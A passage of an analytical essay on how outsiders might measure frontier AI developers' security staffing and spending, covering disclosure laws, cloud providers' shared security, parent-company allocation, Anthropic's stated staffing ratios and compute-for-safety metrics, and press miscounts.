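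JPMorgan had also published figures shortly before a serious breach. In April 2014 Dimon wrote that by the end of that year the bank would be spending more than $250 million a year on cybersecurity and have about 1,000 people working on it. That summer hackers stole contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses. According to The New York Times, they used an employee's stolen password on a server where the bank had failed to install a second login check. The published total could not have led the hackers to that server, but it would not have warned shareholders about it either, which is a reason not to expect too much from such a figure.

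The comparison with banks has limits. JPMorgan's money is spread over many systems and accounts, and the bank can reverse some fraudulent payments or compensate customers for them. An AI developer's most valuable asset is a file that a thief needs to copy only once. Government examiners also inspect the security of large American banks and keep the results confidential, so the public total is not the main check on them. These differences mostly affect how much detail is safe to publish, and they don't explain why one annual total would be safe for a bank but dangerous for an AI company.

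Technology companies have sometimes published spending totals. At a White House meeting in August 2021, Google pledged to invest $10 billion in cybersecurity over five years and Microsoft pledged $20 billion. Both sums included work on products and services for customers, so neither measures what the companies spent protecting themselves.

Fear of rivals and recruiters is a weaker reason for secrecy. Competitors can already find many security engineers by name on professional networking sites, and publishing a total headcount would not identify anyone. A detailed breakdown might help a rival more. If a company reported that four people protected the low-level software on its chips, a rival would know that hiring two of them could do real damage.

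*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible practices attract talented people and push other companies to match them, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. If this works for other safety practices, it should work for security spending. A company that spent more than its rivals could put pressure on them by publishing the fact. But the argument gives low spenders no reason to publish, and a company that doesn't know what its rivals spend can't be sure whether it is a low spender.

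Legal exposure is probably the most serious reason companies leave out security figures. After a breach, lawyers for customers or shareholders would compare the company's spending with its competitors' and argue that it had been negligent. They could also argue that the published figure was misleading. If the hypothetical company of 5,000 people published its broadest figure, 10%, and its weights were then stolen, a plaintiff would point out that only 60 people had been protecting them.

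A company's public statements about its security can expose it to legal action, as happened to the American software company SolarWinds. Russian hackers had used its software to reach thousands of its customers, and in 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of security, accusing them of misleading investors about its defences. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the SEC pursue those based on a security statement on the company's website, which described practices that the SEC alleged SolarWinds did not follow. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. Companies often publish descriptions of their security practices. A clearly defined total for security staff or spending would arguably be safer to publish, because it contains less that could be wrong.

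Companies may also be reluctant to publish a security staffing or spending figure because investors could see a high one as a burden on profits and a low one as carelessness. According to thezvi, Anthropic tries in its prospectus to sound as much like a normal company as possible and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is one commentator's interpretation, but it fits the incentives of a company that is selling shares. Once a company has published a figure, it also has to explain every later fall, even if the cause is that AI now does the work of several analysts.

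### Transparency laws for AI

Laws written for AI developers go further than securities rules in some respects. California's SB 53 lets large developers redact their published safety frameworks where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must describe the nature of its redactions and justify them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

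The public can learn that a company has redacted something and roughly why. The state could later check whether the redaction was justified, since the company must keep the original. But redaction matters little for staffing and spending figures, because the law never required companies to write them down.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them secretly without killing or injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report it under that part of the definition.

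The European Code of Practice has a broader rule. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office, generally within five days of learning of them. They also send the office their full safety framework and a report on each covered model. These documents must describe the company's security goal, meaning which attackers it intends to withstand, and the measures it takes to meet that goal.

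Most of this stays with the regulator. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their defences or expose sensitive commercial information. The Code also requires signatories to provide adequate human and financial resources. An official can ask a company how many people it has and what they cost, and can propose a fine if the company refuses to answer, but EU confidentiality rules would normally keep the answer from the public.

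Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that hasn't signed the code must still meet the AI Act's requirement for an adequate level of cybersecurity, but it can choose a different way to show that it does. Regulators may therefore receive figures they cannot easily compare.

### Lawsuits and whistleblowers

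A lawsuit can force a company to hand over information that no disclosure rule covers. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and in a case about a breach these would include security budgets, requests for more staff and the replies. But judges often let companies keep these documents sealed, and most cases settle before a trial would make them public.

Settlements sometimes specify how much a company must spend on security. After hackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, it agreed in 2019 to spend at least $1 billion on data security and related technology over five years. T-Mobile, a phone company, agreed in 2022 to spend an extra $150 million over two years after its own breach, and disclosed the sum in a filing with the SEC. These are commitments to future spending, and they give little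 indication of what either company had spent before. They also come only after a failure that harmed enough people to support a lawsuit, and the theft of model weights might not harm anyone who could easily sue.

Whistleblowers can reveal conditions while a company still has time to improve them. The best-known precedent is Peiter Zatko, a respected hacker whom Twitter hired as head of security in late 2020 and fired in January 2022. That July he sent a long disclosure to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. The Washington Post and CNN published it in August, and he testified to the Senate in September.

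Outsiders could not have learned from Twitter's annual reports about the security problems that Zatko described. He said about half of the company's roughly 7,000 employees had access to sensitive live systems or user data, about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software, and more than 30% of employees' laptops had automatic updates switched off. He also said the company had about one security incident a week serious enough to report to a government agency.

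Twitter called Zatko's account a false narrative full of inconsistencies and inaccuracies, and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. On most points, readers in 2022 could not independently check who was right. The most useful figures, such as the share of servers that were out of date, measured how well Twitter protected itself. They would have given a better idea of the danger than the security budget.

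The closest case at a frontier developer provides much less information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect against the theft of model weights and research secrets by foreign actors. He said that sharing the memo with board members had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Aschenbrenner published no figures for security staff or spending, and because he worked on alignment, he was less well placed than a head of security to know how many people were protecting the weights.

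SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers must not punish them for certain reports to the authorities, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. An engineer who only thinks that the security team is half the size it should be might not meet that test.

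## Security supplied by parent companies and cloud providers

Even a complete security budget from an AI developer would leave out work that other companies do for it. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI group and xAI belong to larger companies whose central security teams also protect search engines, social networks or rockets. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such parent, but they rent much of their computing power from data centre owners, who guard the buildings, maintain the hardware and run some of the software.

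When a parent company protects its AI unit, the security staff are on the group's payroll, and outsiders can't tell how much of their time goes to AI. A cloud provider's security staff work for a different company, and the developer pays for them as part of the price of computing.

Public documents only partly show how parent companies and their AI units divide security work. Google DeepMind's advertisement for a red-team lead described conventional infrastructure protection as Google's responsibility. xAI has advertised for a data-centre security engineer, so it does at least some of this work itself.

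Some companies are in both arrangements. Anthropic rents computing from Google, which owns a competitor, and from SpaceX, which owns another, xAI. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI arm could cost up to $120.5 billion and run into 2029. A figure for xAI's security staff might therefore include people who protect Anthropic's models. OpenAI also uses several suppliers, and in late 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon.

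### Shared responsibility, from the fence to the password

Cloud companies split security duties with their customers, an arrangement they call "shared responsibility". Amazon Web Services (AWS) is one of Anthropic's main suppliers. Its *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, networks and basic software. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever they put there. These are Amazon's standard terms, and a contract worth tens of billions of dollars may differ from them. Other providers write their own terms.

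Amazon's share of the security work starts at the data centre's perimeter. AWS's *Perimeter Layer* lists guards, fences and intrusion detection among the possible measures, which vary by location. Employees and suppliers must apply for entry and give a business reason, and an access manager reviews the request. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that security staff use video surveillance and biometric checks at the door. Authorised staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice before they reach the server floors, and visitors have an escort throughout.

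AWS's *Infrastructure Layer* describes a separate access review for each layer of a data center, so a technician who maintains the power supply is not automatically allowed into the server rooms. Those rooms have their own electronic locks, and an alarm sounds if someone forces a door or holds it open, according to AWS's *Data Layer*. The servers can also alert staff to attempts to remove data.

Each physical machine has a host operating system and a virtualisation layer, which divides the machine into several virtual ones so that customers can share it without seeing each other's data. AWS operates both (AWS, 2020). The customer must update and patch the guest operating system, which runs inside the virtual machine, secure its own applications and set the firewall rules. It also decides which of its employees can open which files and whether to encrypt those files.

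Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights on servers rented from Amazon. Amazon's guards and locks should stop a thief from walking out with the disks. But if the developer has given 500 employees permission to read the weights, a thief who steals one employee's password can copy them over the network, even if every part of Amazon's system works as intended. Careful permissions would not help much if a flaw in the virtualisation layer let another customer read the server's memory.

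How security work is divided between the cloud provider and the customer also depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual server from Amazon has to patch the operating system itself, whereas Amazon does the patching for a managed database. A developer that buys more managed services could therefore need a smaller security team than another developer with the same protection.

### Security inside the price of computing

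Amazon Web Services (AWS) tells customers, as a benefit, that they get highly secure facilities without having to build and run a data centre. Customers pay for server time, storage and data transfer, and those prices have to cover the guards, the locks and the engineers who maintain the virtualisation layer. Optional security products, such as threat detection, appear separately on the bill. A developer that adds up the security items on its cloud bill will therefore leave out what it pays for basic protection.

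Anthropic's accounts give no detail on security supplied by its cloud providers. Daily Sabah lists the company's computing costs as cloud fees, data-centre facilities and rent, equipment leases and energy, with no mention of security. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Security would be harder to separate than any of those.

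The suppliers' accounts don't show security spending separately either. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Google and Amazon include their deals with Anthropic in their filings only as part of larger totals. SpaceX's prospectus did record a separate agreement at $1.25 billion a month, but that price covers computing capacity as a whole.

Anthropic's minimum commitments to its cloud providers are so large that even a small share for security would matter. According to Daily Sabah, they are about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, a total of $269.4 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, says Amazon's contract runs for ten years from May 2026, Google's from April 2026 to July 2033 and Microsoft's from November 2026 to May 2033.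 If those dates still hold, the minimum payments average about $33 billion a year while all three contracts are running.

Nobody has published the share of that money that pays for security. If it were 1%, Anthropic would be buying about $330 million of security a year from the three providers. A developer with 400 security staff at $1 million each would spend $400 million on them, so counting only its own staff could leave out nearly half of the total. If the share were 0.1%, the providers' contribution would be about $33 million, which an analyst could reasonably ignore.

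Guards probably account for very little of the $11 billion a year, on average, that Anthropic has promised Amazon. Ten round-the-clock guard posts need 42 people, who would cost $4.2 million a year at $100,000 each. Fifty posts would cost $21 million, or 0.2% of the yearly commitment. The engineers who secure the hardware and virtualisation layer probably cost far more, but their work protects every customer at once.

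A percentage of the cloud bill is also a poor guide to security spending, because the bill can include charges for unused capacity, which do not protect anything of Anthropic's. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay the difference if it uses less than the minimum in its Amazon contract.

The totals in the press also differ widely. The draft Reuters saw in September listed $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, and at least $518 billion for six partners together. MarketWatch later estimated up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That estimate includes potential spending as well as fixed commitments. The aggregate figure is redacted in the public filing. The September total included $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom.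 A chip lease may not include a guarded building, so it would be a mistake to apply one security percentage to all these contracts.

Security costs are easier to measure at dedicated sites. Mint reports that the purpose of Amazon's Rainier campus is to train and run Anthropic's models. If the campus has no other customers, every guard there is protecting Anthropic's work, and Amazon could calculate the cost of those guards fairly exactly. It would still have to decide how much of the cost of its central engineering to add.

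### Dividing a parent's security staff

A parent company faces the same problem with its own AI unit. A hypothetical group has 100,000 employees, 5,000 of them in security. Its AI unit has 4% of the employees but uses 30% of the group's computing power. The table shows three ways to assign the security staff.

| Rule | Calculation | Security staff assigned to AI |
|---|---|---|
| By employees | 5,000 × 4% | 200 |
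| By computing power | 5,000 × 30% | 1,500 |
| Part by each | (2,000 × 4%) + (3,000 × 30%) | 980 |

Allocating by employees makes sense for work that grows with the number of people, such as securing laptops, running logins and dealing with fraudulent emails. But if the parent applies the rule to all its security staff, the result doesn't measure how well the parent protects its AI models. The unit has 4,000 employees, so its allocation of 200 security staff is 5% of its workforce. That is the ratio for the whole group, and the rule would give the unit the same 5% however much or little the parent did to protect its models.

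Computing power is a better basis for allocating the staff who protect data centres, hardware and networks. It would give the AI unit 1,500 security staff, equal to 37.5% of its own workforce. That is far above the 5 to 10% that Anthropic expects, although the parent has done nothing unusual. The rule is still rough, because guards protect buildings and AI chips pack a great deal of computing into a small space. The unit could use 30% of the computing power while occupying perhaps 15% of the buildings.

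The mixed rule in the last row assumes that the work of 2,000 security staff depends on people and the work of the other 3,000 depends on machines. It is the most defensible of the three rules, but someone inside the company has to sort the jobs, and outsiders can't check the result. None of the rules accounts for the value of what the staff protect. If the weights are the most valuable thing the group owns, its best investigators may spend far more than 30% of their time protecting them.

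As with joint costs inside a single company, the best figure depends on what it will be used for. If the parent closed the AI unit, the number of security staff it no longer needed might be lower than 200. If the unit left the group, it would probably have to hire many more than 200, and that number is the fairer comparison with an independent developer.

Adding figures from several companies can also count the same spending twice. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on its own security, estimates that another $60 million of its cloud bill pays for the provider's security, and reports $160 million. The provider reports $2 billion for all its security work, including the $60 million. The two reports add up to $2.16 billion, but the work cost $2.1 billion.

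Security software is also counted twice when the provider counts the engineers who write a threat-detection product and the developer counts the fee it pays to use it. Totals can just as easily omit spending. If the developer reports only its own $100 million and the provider publishes nothing, no total includes the other $60 million of protection. An industry total should count each piece of work once, at the company that does it. A separate calculation can then assign the cost to whoever benefits.

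### Company-wide pledges and engineer counts

Parent companies sometimes publish very large security figures, but these don't show how much is spent on securing their AI units. The best known are the five-year pledges that Google and Microsoft made in August 2021, of $10 billion and $20 billion respectively. The White House's *Biden Administration and Private Sector Leaders Announce Ambitious Initiatives* (2021) lists what the money was for. Google's would expand "zero-trust" programmes, which check every user and device instead of trusting those already on the company network, and would help secure the software supply chain and open-source software. Microsoft's would go towards things it sells, by building security into its products and "deliver[ing] advanced security solutions".

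Some of the money was for security outside the companies' own systems. Google also pledged $100 million to outside foundations that look after open-source security. That may well have made Google DeepMind a little safer, since nearly all modern software uses open-source components, but it would have helped DeepMind's competitors in the same way.

Google may also have counted acquisitions toward its $10 billion pledge. In March 2022 Google (2022) agreed to buy Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins for its clients, for about $5.4 billion. TechHQ's *What Does Google's Cybersecurity Buying Spree Mean?* suggested that the purchase helped fulfil the pledge, though Google does not seem to have confirmed this. If it did, this one purchase accounted for more than half of the $10 billion, and most of the money went to Mandiant's shareholders.

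Google's and Microsoft's five-year pledges ended in August 2026, and neither company appears to have published a final account of what it spent. The companies made the pledges more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The pledges average $2 billion a year for Google and $4 billion for Microsoft, but there is no reasonable way to calculate from either figure how much was spent on protecting AI models.

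In April 2025, Microsoft estimated that its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme to improve security, had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Taken literally, that is about 31,200 years of work (34,000 × 11/12). People who quote the figure usually leave out the 11 months.

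In November 2025, Microsoft published two different figures for its security staffing on the same day. *Securing our future* (2025) gives the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full time on security, while *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025) gives 34,000. One post may have reused the April figure. The difference is only 3%, but 1,000 engineers would be a very large security team at any independent AI developer.

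The July announcement of the next report, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), gives no engineer count. It focuses on results. For example, 99.97% of user and device pairs now have logins designed to resist phishing, and more than 732,000 resources are no longer open to the public. These results are more informative about protection than the number of engineers, but they too cover the whole company.

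The equivalent of 35,000 engineers would be about 15% of Microsoft's roughly 228,000 employees, compared with 5 to 10% at Anthropic. These percentages don't measure how well either company protects AI models. The November report covers work on the Azure cloud, Microsoft 365, Windows, Surface computers and security products, so an engineer who makes a laptop driver safer counts as much as one who isolates a computing cluster. Microsoft also doesn't explain in the announcement how it converted part-time work into full-time equivalents.

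Some of the programme does protect AI models. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes a hardware component that guards encryption keys for cloud and AI workloads. Any customer that runs a model on Azure machines with this component could benefit, including Microsoft's competitors. The published reports therefore show only that some of these engineers, but fewer than 35,000, help to protect frontier models.

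### Bringing data centres in-house

Anthropic told investors that it was moving from a cloud-only model towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, which changes who does the security work. In October 2026, it added data-centre physical security and platform security to its roadmap because of its own data-centre construction and its growing use of "bare-metal" machines. These run the customer's software directly on the hardware, without the provider's virtualisation layer. The customer then has to secure more of the low-level software itself, which is presumably part of what Anthropic means by platform security.

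Suppose a provider guards a data centre with 42 people at a cost of $4.2 million a year, and includes this in the price it charges an AI developer for computing. The developer then takes over the site and hires the same guards for the same posts. The developer's security budget rises by $4.2 million, and its computing bill should fall by a similar amount. An outsider who saw only the security budget would conclude that the company had become more careful, even though the guarding had not changed.

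If a developer hires guards through a contractor, its security spending rises by the full price of the contract, but its ratio of security staff to employees barely changes.

When a developer takes over security engineering from its cloud provider, the real cost can rise along with the measured cost. A large provider might employ 300 people to maintain its virtualisation layer and spread their cost over thousands of customers. A developer that replaces this layer with its own software might need 30 engineers just for itself. If each engineer costs $1 million, its spending would rise by $30 million. Protection might also get worse for the first year or two, because the new team would have to learn what the provider's team already knew.

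Moving from a cloud provider to its own site can also improve a developer's security. A provider's technicians can have physical access to machines that hold model weights, even if none of them has permission to read the weights. A developer that runs its own site can decide who has that access and how to vet them, and can separate the site from outside networks more strictly than a provider would for ordinary customers. But these gains depend on how the developer uses its control of the site, and its security budget would rise even if it made none of these changes.

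Anthropic may still have much of its physical security work to do. Its prototypes of highly secured systems were mostly meant to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. The company reported in October that it had not focused on physical controls of the same standard, "in favor of other work". It also planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. Its security spending will probably rise as its own sites open, and part of the increase will pay for work that Amazon, Google or another supplier used to do.

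Accountants handle this kind of change by restating the earlier year on the new basis. Anthropic could do the same by estimating how much of its 2026 cloud bill paid for the providers' guards and engineers, and adding that to its 2026 security spending before comparing it with 2027. It would need the providers' help, because their prices don't list those costs separately. A simpler check is to compare the cost of securing each site, or each megawatt of capacity, before and after a move. This would at least keep a company from appearing to double its security effort just by taking over a building.

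## Team sizes and ratios that companies have stated

No rule requires AI developers to publish a security headcount, but some have volunteered figures that come close to one. The most specific is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which sets out how the company will protect its models as they become more capable. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers most attackers but not states that specifically target the company, to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work".

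### The 5 to 10% expectation

The range goes back at least to version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024. In May 2024, Anthropic wrote that about 8% of its employees were working in security-adjacent areas and that it expected the share to grow. Since 8% is close to the middle of the range, Anthropic may have based the range on its existing staff rather than on a separate estimate of how much work the standard would take.

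The 8% figure is arguably better evidence than the range because it describes people who were already doing the work. But Anthropic had only several hundred employees at the time, so 8% was probably a few dozen people.

Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 (version 3) and now sets out its security plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Press accounts of the staff it moved to security work later that year give headcounts but no percentage. It is therefore safest to quote the range as an expectation from May 2025, not as a current target.

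Applying the range to the roughly 5,300 employees reported in Anthropic's prospectus gives 265 to 530 people, but this estimate holds only if the old expectation turned out to be right and still applies.

The policy required Anthropic to show that it was investing "sufficient resources" in security, and the percentage was its guess at how much staff that would take. It could have met the standard with 4% of its staff or missed it with 12%. On 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic announced that it was applying its ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had presumably decided by then that its resources were sufficient, but it didn't announce the share of employees it had reached.

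Anthropic may well have an internal figure. Version 2.2 required the company to document how it met the standard in a Safeguards Report for its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". If they approved the protections, the board also received the report, and the company had to review the approval at least once a year. Someone preparing these reports would have had good reason to count the security staff, although the policy did not explicitly require a count.

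The expectation also dates from when Anthropic was much smaller. In May 2025 it had very roughly 1,000 employees, so 5 to 10% meant 50 to 100 people. Some security work grows with the workforce, but other work depends more on the number of computing clusters or how determined the attackers are. If none of the work grew with the workforce, the same 50 to 100 people would still be enough at 5,300 employees, where they would be only 1 to 2% of the company.

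That is an extreme case, and there are reasons to expect a higher share. By late 2026 Anthropic was building more of its own data centres and trying to protect itself against stronger attackers than ASL-3 covers. Version 2.2 gave no staffing figure for the next standard, ASL-4, which was meant to withstand attacks by states. I would guess that Anthropic's share in late 2026 was between 5 and 10% if security-adjacent work is defined broadly, but the published evidence doesn't rule out a figure well outside that range.

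The wording is also ambiguous. "Dedicated" suggests people who do this work full time, but "security-adjacent" is undefined and could include an engineer who maintains a login service mainly to keep it fast. Two honest people inside the company could use this wording to count the same staff list and get quite different totals.

There is also little reason to apply the range to other developers. At Alphabet, most of the people counted would protect products other than Google DeepMind's models. A small Chinese developer that rents all its computing could need a lower share than Anthropic, because its suppliers would do more of the security work, or a higher one, because some security jobs are needed at a company of any size.

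### Figures from other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the main Chinese developers do not appear to have stated the size of their security teams or a ratio like Anthropic's. The safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published describe security controls or levels of protection, but not the staff needed to provide them.

Their parent companies and other large technology firms have sometimes given company-wide figures, which vary widely depending on what they include. In the mid-2010s Google told business customers that it employed more than 500 full-time security and privacy professionals, less than 1% of its workforce of around 60,000. In September 2021 Facebook, now Meta, said it had 40,000 people working on safety and security. It had about 68,000 employees, which would make the ratio nearly 60%.

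Facebook and Google counted different groups of people, so the sixtyfold difference between their figures does not measure their relative commitment to security. Facebook's figure included many people who reviewed posts for violence, hate speech and other banned content. Many of them worked for contractors and so were not among the 68,000 employees. Google's figure counted specialists on its own payroll. Someone looking for Meta's security headcount could easily find the 40,000 and not realise that most of those people had nothing to do with keeping intruders out.

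Security chiefs at AI companies have been more willing to discuss priorities than team sizes. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file that holds the model weights. This is one of the few public statements about how a developer divides its effort between protecting weights and other security work, but it covers only his own time. A head of security can spend half the week on weights while most of the team handles accounts, software flaws and audits.

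Companies also announce how many people they have moved to security, but the total number of security staff can't be worked out from that figure alone. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security in 2026, which would be a 50% increase if it previously had 300 security staff, but only 15% if it had 1,000.

News reports also simplified the description of those 150 engineers. Anthropic described their new work as "security, reliability, and privacy". ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes them as focusing "primarily on security", and the Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes them simply as working on security. A reader who saw only the Reuters report would reasonably count all 150 as security staff.

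Anthropic's transfers in November are even harder to use, because the company combined security with alignment, monitoring and safeguards. The only clue to how many people went to each area is which teams they came from. According to Mathur, the dozens of technical staff who had already moved came mainly from pre-training, reinforcement learning (which trains models by rewarding good results) and inference (which runs finished models). People who train models seem better suited to alignment research than to hardening a network. But inference engineers know the systems that hold the weights while models are running, so some of them could be very valuable to a security team.

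### The AI Safety Index questionnaire

A more systematic way to get these figures is to ask every company the same question. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, sends AI developers a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, which grades them on their safety practices. The 2025 questionnaire covered safety teams, whistleblowing policies and outside testing, but it does not seem to have produced a security headcount for any company.

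Answering the questionnaire is voluntary, and some companies have not returned it. A missing response is weak evidence about a company's security staffing. The company might decline because its security team is embarrassingly small, because it dislikes the institute, which has campaigned for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, or because its lawyer advises against answering any survey.

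Even a company willing to answer would need a more precise question than "How large is your security team?" The institute could ask, for example, how many full-time equivalents worked on protecting model weights from theft or tampering on 30 June, with employees and contractors listed separately, and accept answers in bands such as 50 to 100. It could then publish which companies answered, which refused this question and which ignored the whole survey, since each means something different.

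### Anthropic's measurement of computing for safety

The best example of a clearly defined figure covers safety research, not security. In September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its AI research computing that went to safety work. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the share was about 6% in a sample week in July, and 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the week as 13 to 20 July.

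Some research makes models both safer and more capable. A better way of checking a model's reasoning, for example, could expose deception and improve its answers. Anthropic counted computing that helped both equally as capability work, which makes the 6% a conservative figure for safety. Suppose that out of every 100 units of research computing, 6 went to safety, 14 helped both equally and 80 went to capability. Anthropic's rule would give 6%, splitting the shared work evenly would give 13%, and counting all of it as safety would give 20%. Because Anthropic stated its rule, readers who prefer another one still know that Anthropic's lowers the safety figure.

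The two percentages also imply that, allowing for rounding, AI directed no more than about half of the research computing that week, though Anthropic did not state this directly. The 6% is an average over all AI research computing, including the part that AI directed, which had a safety share of 12%. If AI directed a quarter of the computing, that part contributed 3 percentage points (12% × 0.25), and the other three quarters must have had a safety share of 4% to contribute the remaining 3. If AI directed half, that part contributed all 6 points, leaving none for safety work led by people.

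A single week may not be typical. If safety work uses 6 units out of 100 and the company then starts a training run that uses another 50, the safety share falls to 4% (6/150), even though the safety work hasn't changed. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, which should help. It also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Nobody has offered to verify a security headcount in this way.

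In July 2023, OpenAI made a much larger but less clearly defined commitment. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this and that OpenAI had repeatedly rejected the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI had not published how it would measure the 20% or how much was due each year, so outsiders could not check its progress.

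Anthropic's 6% probably included little or no security work. It was a share of the computing used for AI research, which would not normally include a program that searches login records for intruders. Infobae's examples are alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations, none of which protects model weights from theft. The article's wording doesn't settle the question, because the Spanish word *seguridad* means both safety and security.

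Security's share of computing power would still miss most of the labour. ITPro's list of Anthropic's security improvements in August includes blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, retiring old internal services and checking identities more strictly. Engineers may need months to make these changes without breaking other people's work, but the changes use almost no computing power. Other security work, such as having unreleased models try to break out of their own test environments, uses a lot of computing power, so this measure would give it far too much weight.

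Suppose a security team has 400 people who cost $1 million each a year and uses $20 million of computing, which is less than 5% of its total cost. An alignment team of 20 people on the same pay might use $80 million of computing, or 80% of its total cost. Alignment would look four times as large as security if measured by computing, even though security's total spending would be more than four times as large, at $420 million against $100 million. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic warned that computing is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on human expertise, a warning that applies even more strongly to security.

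Anthropic chose computing as a metric partly because outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are expensive and scarce, so companies keep detailed records of what runs on them. They have no such record of an engineer's week, and someone has to judge afterwards how much of it was spent on security.

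Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter version that covers all of a company's computing. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, who ran it and the type of work, then publish the share that went to making models more capable. Their example log has a separate category for monitoring, which is closer to security than anything in Anthropic's figures. But they designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it mainly separates capability research from everything else, and groups security with serving customers.

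Dean and Larsen also expect companies to try to cheat, and estimate that careful auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would be tolerable when measuring capability research, which uses 66% of the computing in their example of an unrestricted company, but it could easily be larger than the entire share that goes to security.

Press coverage can lose the careful definition behind a measurement, as it did with Anthropic's. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. The original numbers covered only research computing and counted safety research in general. They were also two separate measurements, not the ends of a range. A reader who took "safety monitoring" to mean watching for intruders could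 conclude that Anthropic uses up to 12% of its computing for security, which the measurement does not support.

### Olson's count of safety staff

Journalists have also tried to count staff from outside the companies. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) looked at how AI companies were staffed and concluded that everyone focused on making the technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson calls this "a rough estimate" and compares investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to spending on making systems more powerful.

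An airliner on that route usually carries between 200 and 400 people, so the comparison suggests a few hundred safety staff across several companies. The result depends heavily on which roles count as safety-oriented. Many people who do safety work have general titles such as "research engineer", so an outsider relying on titles would miss them. Including every employee with "trust and safety" in their title would give a much higher number. This may not matter much for Olson's argument, because even three times as many people would still be few compared with the companies' total staff.

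Olson's subject was whether AI itself is safe, including its errors and its effects on users' mental health, so the estimate would not normally include a network engineer who keeps hackers away from the weights. This limits its use for measuring security staffing. Anthropic's old expectation implies a few hundred people in security and security-adjacent work at that one company. If both numbers are even roughly right, a single developer could have as many people in this work as several developers together have in safety, because the two numbers count mostly different people.

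A count of safety staff can't show which of two companies has more security staff. One developer might have 300 alignment researchers and 100 security engineers, while another has 100 alignment researchers and 400 security engineers. The first would have three times as many safety staff, but the second would have four times as many people guarding its models. The two numbers can also change independently. If Anthropic moves a researcher from pre-training to alignment, its safety headcount rises by one, but its model weights are no better protected.

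## Job postings and professional profiles

Outsiders can try to count an AI developer's security staff using its job postings and public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. The postings show which roles the company wants to fill, and the profiles show who lists it as their current employer.

### Epoch AI's study of job postings

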